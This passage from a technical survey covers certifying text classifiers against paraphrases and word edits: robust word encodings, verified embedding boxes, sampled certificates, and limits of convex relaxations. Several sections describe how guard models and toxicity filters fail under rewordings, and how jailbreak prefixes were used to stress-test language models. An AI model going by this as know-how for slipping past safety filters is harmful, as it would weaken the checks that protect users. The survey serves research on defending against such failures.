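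Models do fail on such rewordings. Pinneri and Louizos found that a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, although both are refusals. They trained guard models to give all the paraphrases of a reply similar scores. For the larger LLaMA Guard, this cut the average share of replies with at least one label-changing paraphrase from 44.5% to 24.7%. But when the test paraphrases imitated legalese, pirate talk and other unfamiliar styles, the training raised the share from 6.5% to 10.0% among replies that the model had confidently rated safe.

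Training a model on a sample of paraphrases proves nothing about its behavior on the rest. Certifying it against all of them requires handling them together, either by merging them before classification or by enclosing them in a region that a verifier can check.

### Giving several words the same code

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, put a fixed encoding function in front of the classifier. It replaces each word with a code that several words may share, and the classifier sees only the codes. If *α* is the encoding function and *g* is the classifier, the system's answer is *g*(*α*(*x*)). Rewrites with the same codes always get the same label, so the verifier needs to run *g* only once for each member of

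{ *α*(*x′*) : *x′* in *B*(*x*) }.

Jones and colleagues designed their codes for typos. In each word, an attacker may insert, delete or replace one letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but may not change the first or last letter. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under these rules, and the average SST review has about 10⁹⁷.

To build the codes, they took 100,000 common English words and linked any two that share a typo. "At" and "aunt" are linked because both can become "aut". The simplest scheme gives each group of words connected by links its own code, so no typo can change a word's code. These groups can contain many unrelated words, so a second scheme splits them. It gives an ambiguous typo the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. "Aet", for example, could be "at" or "abet", and gets the code for "at". If "abet" has a different code, misspelling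 it as "aet" changes its code.

As with substitutions, the number of possible encodings of a text is the product of the number of options for each word, but most words have only one code. Under the second scheme, 66% of SST reviews had only one encoding. Jones and colleagues could therefore calculate robust accuracy exactly, except that they counted the 0.009% of texts with more than 10,000 encodings as failures.

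The table shows average results for six language tasks, with BERT as the classifier in every row.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computed |
| With a learned typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computed |
| One code per linked group | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Split groups | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

### Stable codes and lost distinctions

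An encoding that gave every word the same code would be perfectly stable and useless. One that gave every word its own code would lose nothing but would protect against nothing. Jones and colleagues balance two scores, stability and fidelity. Stability falls as frequent words gain possible codes. Fidelity falls when words that share a code are hard to tell apart, and the loss depends on how common they are. For two words with frequencies *a* and *b*, their formula gives a loss of

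2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose "at" makes up 0.4% of all words, "about" 0.2% and "abet" 0.0001%. The penalty for merging "at" with "about" is about 0.27%, compared with about 0.0002% for merging "at" with "abet". In the second case, the classifier learns to treat the shared code as "at", which is nearly always right.

Their algorithm starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly makes the merger that most improves a weighted sum of the two scores. As the weight on fidelity increases, clean accuracy rises, but so does the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore rises at first and then falls.

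The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the task. With split groups, it was 3.9 points when the model judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, but 15.5 points on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Merging lowers accuracy much less when the permitted changes cannot chain. Jones and colleagues also tested an attacker who can reorder the inner letters of each word. Any result of two such reorderings can also be reached with one, so a code merges only words that differ in the order of their inner letters, such as "trial" and "trail". Robust accuracy against this attack was 81.4%, compared with 70.0% for the same kind of codes against typos.

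Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend easily to synonyms, but it would have to break the chains of synonyms to avoid a group like the one with 19,122 words. They consider changes in sentence structure harder to handle. Coding word by word preserves word order, so "the council approved the plan" and "the plan was approved by the council" get different codes. Sorting the codes alphabetically would remove the effect of order, but it would also merge "are you a robot" with "you are a robot".

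### Rewriting every input with a language model

A language model could rewrite each message in a standard form before the classifier reads it. For example, every question about the chatbot's identity might become "Are you a machine?" If all the rewordings produced exactly that sentence, one run of the classifier would cover them all. But the language model and the classifier together form another text classifier. Certifying it this way would require proving that the language model, which is far larger than most classifiers, turns every rewording into that exact sentence.

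Word codes avoid this problem because a program can look up every code that a word's typos can reach, but a learned rewriter allows no such lookup. Jones and colleagues make this point about typo correctors, whose mistakes can mislead the classifier. Calculating robust accuracy would then require searching all the misspelled versions. The 35.3% in the table shows that such mistakes are easy to provoke.

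A rewriter can also change a text's correct label. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DiffTextPure, which corrupts a prompt and has a language model reconstruct it. In one example, "hack into" became "log into". This makes a chatbot's reply safer, but a classifier meant to flag hacking requests would no longer receive one. The paper also says that a practical language model may not reconstruct text as an ideal purifier would.

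If the rewriter could only produce sentences from a short list, the classifier's label for each one would be easy to check. But the rewriter's choice of sentence would then determine the label, and that choice would remain uncertified. Adding randomness can restore a guarantee, as with masking, but the guarantee is then measured in changed words. *MaskPure* (2024), which randomly purifies text before classifying it, defines robustness this way, so a restructured sentence still counts as many changes.

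### Drawing a box around a sentence's paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues leave the text unchanged and use Sentence-BERT to encode each sentence as a single vector. A small neural network then classifies each sentence using 30 numbers. If the encoder works well, paraphrases get similar vectors even if they share few words.

One method generates variants of each sentence, encodes them along with the original, and draws the smallest box that contains the vectors, as interval methods do for the alternatives to a single word. Before drawing the box, it rotates the axes to match the directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes the box smaller. The tightest convex shape around the vectors would be more precise, but the number of steps needed to compute it grows roughly as the number of vectors to the power of half the number of dimensions. For 17 vectors in 30 dimensions, that is about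 3 × 10¹⁸ steps.

Some variants contain typos or small word changes, such as a repeated word or a different tense. Others were reworded by language models. Casadio and colleagues first used Polyjuice, a model that generates altered sentences, and later asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase each sentence five times. For example, "How long will I be contagious?" became "Will I be contagious for long?"

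A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. Interval bounds would often be too loose, but this network has only about 4,000 weights, so more exact methods such as branch and bound are feasible. When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier picks a ReLU unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it is positive. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter, and the verifier can keep splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample.

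### How many boxes pass and what they contain

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets. One contains questions that a chatbot should answer by disclosing that it is a machine, mixed with other questions, and the other contains medical and non-medical queries. They compared boxes built from variants with fixed-size cubes around each sentence and with one large box around almost the whole class. The table gives the share of regions verified for an ordinarily trained network and the share of newly generated variants that fell inside any region.

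| Region | Robot questions: verified | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical: verified | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, 0.005 each way | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, 0.05 each way | 1.79% | 38.47% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around variants | 11.69% | 47.67% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| One large box | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

(The figures for the smallest cubes and the large box come from a less precise verifier, ERAN. The others come from Marabou.)

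The smallest cubes are easy to verify because they contain very little. For the medical queries, they held only 10 of 11,209 new variants. The boxes built from variants were easier to verify than cubes of similar volume and held more new variants, so a region's shape matters as well as its size.

Casadio and colleagues improved the results further by searching each box for the point that the network handled worst and training on those points. Marabou then verified 45.12% of the robot boxes and 82.24% of the medical ones, while test accuracy fell by only about one point. Another verifier, α,β-CROWN, raised the medical figure to 88.41%. Adding the variants to the training data instead made verification worse, lowering the medical figure to 38.22%.

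The shares of new variants need more caution because they count every box, including those that no verifier certified. If the certified boxes contained only a proportional share, they would hold about 22% of the robot variants and 25% of the medical ones. The new robot variants were also all typos and small word changes, and Polyjuice supplied only one of a dozen kinds of medical variant. The 47.67% therefore does not measure how well the boxes cover restructured questions.

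With Vicuna's rewordings included and the least similar variants removed, Marabou verified 21.89% of the robot boxes and 73.47% of the medical ones. Casadio and colleagues report that the verified boxes contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the variants. But the boxes were drawn around most of those variants, so these figures largely repeat the share of boxes verified and don't measure how well the boxes cover paraphrases from other writers.

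Checking the boxes is no longer the slow part. The boxes became a benchmark, safeNLP, in an annual contest for neural-network verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists proofs and counterexamples for individual boxes that took seconds. The 2026 contest still used the benchmark, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

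### The embedding gap

Verifiers prove statements about vectors rather than the sentences users care about, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be a point that no text can produce. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, had noted the same problem for word vectors, where a region around a text contains both meaningful and meaningless texts. They avoided it in some cases by certifying a region large enough to contain every possible replacement for a word.

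A box may also contain sentences with a different meaning. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence helps to define a box, a certificate for the box proves that the classifier mislabels the sentence. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the robot dataset. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% did not.

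Casadio and colleagues tested whether verified boxes contained any variants of sentences from the opposite class. At most 3 of 3,400 robot boxes did, and none of the medical ones. One of the sentences they found was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?" The result is encouraging, but like a failed attack, it doesn't rule out other such sentences in the boxes.

Boxes also miss genuine paraphrases, and simple probability suggests why. Suppose a box is drawn around *k* random vectors and a new vector comes from the same distribution. On any one axis, the new value is equally likely to take any rank among the *k* + 1 values, so it lies inside the box's range with probability (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). If the *m* axes are independent, the chance of lying inside on all of them is

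[(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1)]^*m*.

With 30 axes, the expected share is about 0.02% for 7 vectors and 3% for 17, and reaching 90% would take about 570. The measured shares are much higher, probably because the coordinates are related and a variant can fall into a neighbouring sentence's box. Still, a handful of paraphrases is a poor guide to the full range in 30 dimensions.

The encoder is outside the proof altogether. If *E*(*x′*) is the vector that the encoder gives to a text *x′*, the perturbation set is

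*B*(*x*) = { *x′* : *E*(*x′*) is in the box around *x* }.

The certificate is valid for this set, but nobody can tell whether a sentence belongs to it without encoding the sentence. A program that can do that could just run the classifier instead. The certificate is useful for sentences that haven't been tested yet, but for those it depends on an unproved assumption about where the encoder will map them.

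Casadio and colleagues reply that no perfect embedding is possible, because no program can fully compute similarity of meaning, and that every field that uses machine learning has some version of the gap. They want researchers to measure it and report the results alongside the share of regions verified. They also propose placing the verified classifier in front of a chatbot as a filter that would send sensitive questions to a system with fixed replies. A harmless question that falls inside a verified box would then get an unnecessary disclosure, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

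This is a good solution for boxes that contain too much, but the filter may miss a genuine question that falls outside every verified box. Casadio and colleagues suggest running the classifier on those questions too, although it has no certificate outside the boxes.

### Boxes for a whole category of harmful prompts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied similar boxes to filters built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the boxes around the last-layer vectors of 10,000 known toxic prompts instead of around paraphrases of one sentence. After that layer, the filter only computes a weighted sum and applies a function that never decreases, so interval bounds give the exact lowest score in a box.

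None of the three filters passed, whether Kezins and colleagues used one large box or several smaller ones. Some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below every threshold tested. The filters were therefore wrong about real text, and their failures were not false alarms caused by empty corners of the boxes.

Kezins and colleagues also built boxes from 9,900 toxic prompts and tested them on another 100. A single box contained 83% of the new prompts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama, although Llama's filter was the most accurate of the three. They suggest that Llama spreads toxic prompts over a wider region. The number of dimensions may explain much of the difference. With 9,900 vectors, the formula for independent axes gives an expected share of 86% for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and 44% for Llama's 4,096.

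When a box fails, the verifier can identify the worst point but cannot turn it back into a prompt, so developers don't get a new example to train on. Even a successful certificate would cover only the final step, which in Llama uses about 4,100 of its eight billion weights.

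## Guarantees for most rewrites instead of all

A model that no verifier can certify against all rewrites may still give the right answer on nearly all of them. This weaker claim is much easier to support, because the share of rewrites the model gets right can be estimated by drawing rewrites at random and running the model on them.

### How many samples it takes

Let *p* be the share of rewrites in *B*(*x*) that the model labels correctly, and let *p̂* be the same share in a sample of *N* rewrites drawn independently and uniformly from *B*(*x*). The claim is that *p̂* lies within *ε* of *p* with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

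Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance of a larger error:

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 · exp(−2*Nε*²).

The claim holds if the right-hand side is at most *δ*. Dividing by 2, taking logarithms and solving for *N* gives

*N* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

With *ε* and *δ* both at 0.01, ln(200) is about 5.3, and dividing that by 0.0002 gives 26,492 samples. If the model labels 99.5% of them correctly, its true share of correct labels is at least 98.5%, with 99% confidence.

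As in randomized smoothing, the number of samples does not depend on the size of the set, so 26,492 samples are enough for the 10³¹ versions of the median IMDB review. At 2,300 runs a second, roughly the speed of the exhaustive checks on BERT, that takes about 12 seconds. Halving *ε* for more precision quadruples the number of samples, while cutting *δ* from 1% to 0.01% for more confidence slightly less than doubles it.

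### What is left for an attacker

If 1% of 10³¹ rewrites fail, an attacker has 10²⁹ failures to look for. A perfect result on the sample doesn't change this much. If all 26,492 sampled rewrites get the right label, the failing share is below about 0.017% with 99% confidence, which still leaves room for more than 10²⁷ failures. Ruling out even a single failure this way would take about 4.6 × 10³¹ random draws, more than the set has members. (The sampled certificates of randomized smoothing, by contrast, do cover the worst case.)

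Whether the average is good enough depends on who chooses the wording. People who ask a medical chatbot about a rash are not trying to make it fail. If their wordings resemble the sample and 1% of the sample fails, a service that receives a million messages a day will mishandle about 10,000 of them, and the operator can decide whether that is acceptable.

A spammer can keep rewording a message until one version gets through. If the filter fails on 1% of rewrites, 100 random attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers search more cleverly than random and can reuse or share whatever works, so the worst case is what matters when defending against them.

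A guarantee for most rewrites only partly suits the disclosure rule for chatbots. Most people who ask whether they are talking to a machine are sincere, so the average failure rate across phrasings shows how often the chatbot will fail them. But each failure, however rare, breaks a law that requires disclosure every time.

### Easy to fool on purpose, hard to fool by accident

Yang and colleagues measured the share *p* for 1,000 test texts from each of three tasks. They drew 5,000 random rewrites per text, with up to a quarter of the words changed, which was enough to estimate *p* to within 0.025 with 99.5% confidence. Their attack had fooled BERT on 89.9% of IMDB reviews by changing an average of 4.52 words. Yet on 90.66% of reviews, BERT labelled more than nine-tenths of the random rewrites correctly.

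These results are compatible because the attack and the random sample involve very different rewrites. Suppose a review has 215 words with five alternatives each, and up to 53 words may change. Each further change multiplies the number of possible versions, so about 94% of the permitted versions change exactly 53 words, and fewer than one in 10⁷⁰ change five or fewer. A uniform sample therefore consists of reviews with about a quarter of their words replaced at random, and in practice never includes the lightly edited reviews that the attack produces.

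Suppose that four particular replacements always flip the model's prediction when they occur together. A random version with 53 changes includes all four about once in 185,000 draws, so a sample of 5,000 would probably contain no such version. If no other replacements flipped the prediction, the measured share of versions with an unchanged prediction would then be 100%, even though an attacker could flip it by making just those four replacements.

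Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how people write. They suppose that a writer picks each word at random from its list of synonyms. Every text in the perturbation set is then one that someone might naturally have written, and a failure is an ordinary mistake, like those a model makes on its test set. The model does well in practice because it makes these mistakes on only a small share of the perturbation set.

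But the experiment assumes that rewrites are sampled uniformly at random and doesn't test whether real ones are. Uniform sampling is as likely to pick an obscure synonym as a common one, and it picks each word independently, whereas people prefer familiar words and keep a consistent tone. Human raters also judged that many successful word-substitution attacks had changed the meaning, so the failures can't all be natural rewordings.

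Yang and colleagues also describe the failures as "almost everywhere and close to the normal point", a claim their exhaustive checks can test. On IMDB, 12.7% of reviews had a failure within one change and 25.9% within two. With five alternatives per word, a review has about 1,076 versions with up to one change and about 576,000 with up to two. If failures were scattered independently and at the same rate in every review, the one-change result would imply a rate of about one in 8,000 versions. Each review would then have around 70 failures within two changes, and almost no review would pass. In fact, 74% passed, so the failures must be concentrated in certain reviews.

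When the text is short, however, failures close to the original are not especially rare among its neighbours. On SNLI, Yang and colleagues changed only the second sentence of each pair, which averages eight words. A single swap was enough to make BERT misclassify the pair in 71.4% of cases. An eight-word sentence has at most 41 versions with up to one change, so even one failure is more than 2% of them.

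The measurements show that random synonym swaps rarely hurt BERT's performance on long reviews. Testing whether the same is true of the rewordings people actually choose would require a sample of those rewordings.

### The guarantee belongs to the distribution

When a language model writes the paraphrases, some are far more likely than others and many never appear. The sampling bound still holds, but *p* is now the chance that the classifier is right on a paraphrase drawn from that language model. If the language model mostly produces near-copies of the original text, almost any classifier will look robust.

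A bound can carry over from the generator's paraphrases to users' own wordings under an extra assumption. Suppose that, apart from a fraction *η* of what users write, no wording is more than *K* times as likely to come from a user as from the generator. Then

failure rate for users ≤ *K* × failure rate for the generator + *η*.

With a failure rate of 1% on the generator's rewrites, *K* = 5 and *η* = 10%, the failure rate on users' rewrites is at most 15%. If the generator never turns "Are you a robot?" into a question that begins with "Am I", all such questions count towards *η*. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) uses an inequality of the same form to extend a bound from uniform random changes to other distributions. *K* and *η* are hard to determine because nobody has a full description of how users write.

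Pinneri and Louizos' results show how much the choice of distribution can matter. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian, only 0.06% of replies that the model confidently rated safe had an ordinary paraphrase that changed the label. With the unfamiliar styles, such as legalese and pirate talk, the figure was 18.90%.

Their flip rate counts a reply as a failure if any of its paraphrases changes the label, so it is also not an estimate of 1 − *p*. Suppose each reply has 15 paraphrases and each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of flipping the label. The flip rate would be 54%, even though the guard model handles 95% of paraphrases correctly. It would be higher with more paraphrases per reply.

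### Certifying a language model's answers

In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) certified how often language models answer questions correctly from passages in the prompt. They published a later version as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026).

The prompts come from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. A program starts at a fixed entry, such as "paracetamol overdose", follows a random chain of links and writes a question about what lies at the end. It chooses among synonyms for the entries and links, and adds passages containing the facts needed to answer. A harder version also shuffles the passages and inserts distractors, which are passages about related entries that lead to a wrong answer. The questions are multiple choice, so the program can mark the answers automatically.

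Each certificate uses 250 random prompts and takes 10 to 20 minutes. Chaudhary and colleagues calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of correct answers. This interval is tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality when the share of correct answers is far from one half. With 212 correct answers out of 250, Clopper–Pearson gives about 80% to 89%, and Hoeffding gives 76% to 93%.

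The table shows average results for 50 starting points in Wikidata5m, a graph of general knowledge. The fixed prompts always use the same name for each entry and link.

| Model | Accuracy on fixed prompts | Bounds with varied names | Bounds with shuffling and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80–89% | 62–74% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 81% | 72–83% | 43–56% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 63% | 54–66% | 33–45% |
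| Llama (1B) | 38% | 30–41% | 22–33% |

Varying the names made little difference, since the accuracy on fixed prompts falls inside the bounds in all four rows. The large drop came with the shuffled passages and distractors, which change the information around a question more than its wording, so these figures only partly reflect the effect of paraphrase. Each interval also has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so two or three of the 50 intervals behind each average may be wrong.

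The same method can cover a relation between several answers. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. They put the same random prefix before every prompt in a set and used a separate program to check the answers for bias. Some of the prefixes were built from known jailbreaks, which are texts people wrote to get around a model's safety training. Chaudhary and colleagues still call the result a certificate of average-case behaviour, because a random mixture of jailbreaks is not the most damaging prefix possible.

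*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for defining such prompt distributions. A Lumos program samples parts of a graph, turns them into prompts and calculates bounds from the number of acceptable answers. The language can express earlier certificates for multi-turn conversations, where each question is a point in the graph and a random path gives the sequence of questions.

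Some of the Lumos results prove that a model fails. With 95% confidence, Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts from an adversarial distribution. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so for this test Chaudhary and colleagues combined random sampling of prompts with Beaver, a verifier that bounds the probability of a leak across all answers to a prompt.

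Chaudhary and colleagues argue that isolated failures are inevitable because the space of prompts is so large, so sampling provides the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed models. This is plausible for a chatbot used without modification but too strong as a general claim, because an operator who deploys a majority vote can get a worst-case guarantee from the model's outputs alone.

### Guarantees for texts nobody has tested

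A certificate for one review applies only to that review, while a population-level certificate covers a new text drawn from the same source, together with a random change to it.

Zhou and colleagues built their guarantee from certificates for single examples. They measured how much random changes shift the margin between the correct label and its rivals. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a tenth of values can lie more than 3.16 standard deviations from their average. In the simplest case, if the margin is larger than the average drop plus 3.16 standard deviations, the prediction therefore stays correct under at least 90% of random changes.

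If *s* out of *m* randomly chosen examples pass this test, then with probability at least 1 − *ψ*,

accuracy on a new, randomly changed example ≥ (1 − *φ*) × [*s*/*m* − √(ln(2/*ψ*) / (2*m*))],

where *φ* is the permitted failure rate for a certified example. The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, with examples as the samples. Making more rewrites of the same examples does not shrink it, because they say nothing about how the next example will differ.

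Zhou and colleagues took 200 examples from each classification task, made 200 random changes to each example and used *φ* = 0.1 and *ψ* = 0.05. Some changes affected only the format, such as replacing "Option 1:" with "Option i):". Others added typos, markup or invisible characters, and none of the changes were paraphrases in the usual sense.

These changes tended to shift a label's score in a consistent direction, so Zhou and colleagues also tested a correction that predicts the shift and subtracts it. The table gives the average guaranteed accuracy across tasks, computed with Chebyshev's inequality.

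| Model | Format changes | Format changes, corrected | Text changes | Text changes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 3.7% | 22.9% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.0% | 37.9% | 19.0% | 42.8% |

The correction usually lowered accuracy on unchanged prompts, by 16.4% on average for Llama when it was fitted to text changes.

The guarantees are low mostly because the bounds are loose. On a task of choosing a title for a short story, the corrected Qwen model passed the test on 94.3% of 70 examples. From this, the formula gives a guarantee of 70.2%, although measured accuracy on separate changed examples was 100%. Even if all 70 examples had passed, the guarantee would have been only 75%.

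The certificates for single examples depend on estimated limits on how far the margin shifts, and the stated confidence does not account for error in those estimates. Zhou and colleagues tested the certificates on changes they had not used for the estimates. In every combination of model and task, accuracy on the certified examples was at least 91.9%, above the promised 90%.

A direct count would give a tighter population-level bound. If the model correctly labels all 70 newly drawn texts, each changed once at random, its accuracy on such texts is above 95.8% with 95% confidence. The single-example certificates still help identify which texts have a comfortable margin, but an operator who only wants the average can skip them.

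## Coverage, tightness and cost compared

Making a verifier cover more rewrites, get closer to the true worst case or run faster usually means giving up something else, often the model's accuracy on unaltered text. Certified accuracy alone doesn't show these tradeoffs. For example, one verifier might certify 90% of texts against any two word changes and another 70% against synonym swaps in every word, and neither result is clearly better.

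### Counting the texts in a certified region

Masking certificates cover only substitutions, while deletion certificates also cover insertions and deletions, so a radius of two means different things for the two methods. To compare them, Huang and colleagues introduced certified cardinality in *CERT-ED*. This is the number of texts inside the certified region. For a text of *n* words, a vocabulary of *V* words and up to *r* substitutions, it is

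Σ over *i* from 0 to *r* of C(*n*, *i*) · (*V* − 1)^*i*.

Huang and colleagues set *V* to 50,265, the size of RoBERTa's vocabulary. A 231-word review then has about 6.7 × 10¹³ versions with up to two substitutions, and allowing insertions and deletions roughly triples the count.

On IMDB, the median certified region held about 3 × 10¹⁴ texts for deletion and 10¹⁴ for masking. The median radius was two, so these texts all lie within two edits of the original. Most are nonsense, because an edit can put any word anywhere. If every word in the 231-word review had five acceptable alternatives, only about 665,000 of the versions with up to two substitutions, or one in 100 million, would use acceptable words.

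The region also leaves out nearly all the useful rewrites. In a 24-word text with three synonyms per word, a certificate for up to two word substitutions covers about 7 × 10¹¹ texts. Only 2,557 of these take their substitutions solely from the synonym lists. The lists allow 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so the certificate covers about one in 110 billion of them.

Cardinality also exaggerates differences in radius. Allowing a third substitution in the 231-word review multiplies the count by nearly four million. AdaptDel's gain of up to 30 orders of magnitude is an example of this exaggeration. Huang and colleagues' detailed results show an even larger increase in median cardinality for spam emails, from about 10³⁹ to 10⁷³, while the mean radius rose from 5.0 to 12.4 edits, or from about 2% to 5% of the words in an average email. On IMDB, the median cardinality hardly changed. (The published table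 mislabels these two datasets, but their clean accuracies identify them.) Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve similar meaning.

Enlarging the certified region can reduce accuracy a lot, depending on the task. The table shows what happened when Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95%. The Yelp task is to predict a review's rating on a five-point scale.

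| Dataset | Clean accuracy at 50% | Clean accuracy at 95% | Mean radius at 50% | Mean radius at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 67.89% | 48.40% | 0.16 | 1.41 |
| IMDB | 94.64% | 85.25% | 0.34 | 4.26 |
| LUN | 99.32% | 96.19% | 0.53 | 9.64 |
| Spam emails | 98.15% | 97.69% | 0.53 | 11.58 |

Certifying the spam filter against 11 edits lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point, while certifying the Yelp classifier against little more than one edit lowered its accuracy by 19 points. Neighbouring Yelp ratings may differ by only a few words, which are often missing from the copies used in the vote. A higher deletion rate cannot extend the certificate to the whole text, because each copy would then keep at most 0.69 words on average.

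### The same method on different synonym lists

The choice of synonym lists can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), Zhao, Ma and colleagues compared three methods on Jia and colleagues' lists. They left out the language-model filter and let any number of words change. Their own method, CISS, combines interval bounds with a random vote.

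| Method | Certified accuracy, Yelp | Certified accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, convolutional network | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| SAFER, BERT | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS, BERT | 90.58% | 76.45% |

SAFER had certified 87.4% of IMDB reviews with BERT using its own, simpler lists, 18 points more than here. Interval bounds had certified 74.2% with the language-model filter on. The experiments also differed in other ways, but longer lists probably explain much of both declines.

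Zhao and colleagues also attacked all three systems. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 78.29% for CISS and 74.80% for interval bounds. True robust accuracy is therefore within two points of the certified figure for CISS and within about six for interval bounds. Interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT itself.

### A limit on bounding each layer separately

Linear bounds and zonotopes enclose the bent graph of each ReLU in a convex region (one without dents or holes). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved a limit on such methods in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. If a method encloses the activation functions of each layer separately, its bound can be no better than the one from the smallest convex region around each function, which is a triangle for a ReLU.

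A small example shows why even the best triangles can fail. Suppose the wording of a text can move a number *x* anywhere between −1 and 1, and the classifier is right when

score = ReLU(*x*) − 2 · ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + 0.3

is above zero. The lowest true score is 0.3, so the classifier is robust. At *x* = 0, both ReLU terms are zero. But the second term is 0 at *x* = −1 and 0.5 at *x* = 1, and a convex region has to contain the straight line between those two points. At *x* = 0, the region therefore allows the second term to be 0.25, which lowers the bound on the score to −0.2. No method in this class can certify the text.

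Branch and bound avoids the problem by splitting the range at *x* = 0.5. The second ReLU is a straight line on each side, so both halves give the exact minimum of 0.3. The verifier must now solve two subproblems, and each further unit it splits on can double that number.

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 processor-years to measure the limit of layer-by-layer relaxation on image classifiers. For one network trained on adversarial images of handwritten digits, a fast verifier certified 28.7% of the images, the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation certified 38.4%, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit certified 65.6%. Training a network of the same design with the relaxation removed most of the gap, giving 81.7%, 82.8% and 85.6% respectively.

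They also compared certified radii with the smallest changes an attack needed to succeed. For digit classifiers trained without certification, those changes were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius, even with the best relaxation.

Salman and colleagues ran no tests on text. Their theorem covers convex input sets, including the boxes around word vectors, but it assumes a feedforward network and so does not directly cover attention. The transformer verifiers of Shi and Liu probably still face a similar limit on tightness, because they bound each product in an attention layer separately.

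*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) later got past the limit without splitting and without analysing several units together. It derives a tighter region for a single unit and a fast verifier that beats the strongest method subject to the original limit. Its experiments used a public collection of verification benchmark networks, not text classifiers.

### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

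Tighter bounds certify more texts on a fixed network, but training with them can produce a network that is harder to certify. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on handwritten digits with each of five relaxations. They measured tightness on a normally trained network as the area under the curve of the share of inputs certified at each radius, so a higher number means tighter bounds.

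| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals for ReLUs, exact linear layers | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals inside, linear bounds for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| Linear bounds | 3.36 | 70.2% |

This problem arises because ordinary training fails to find the best network for the tighter relaxation. If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, it certifies every example that the looser one certifies on the same network. Jovanović and colleagues use this to prove that the best network for the tighter relaxation has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best network for the looser one, so a perfect training algorithm would avoid the problem.

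Training changes the weights in small steps that follow the gradient of the loss, but some tight bounds jump when a weight barely changes. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(*x* + *w*) + 1, where *x* lies between −1 and 1 and *w* is a weight. When *w* is just below zero, the usual rule for linear bounds uses a lower line with slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 1. When *w* is just above zero, the rule switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to about 0, while the interval bound stays at 1. The gradient on either side of zero does not reflect this drop.

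Zonotope bounds have no such jumps, but they depend on the weights in a much more complicated way. When Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights along a line, interval bounds changed in straight segments, while zonotope bounds changed as ratios of polynomials. For a network with two ReLU layers of 100 units each, these polynomials could have a degree as high as 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

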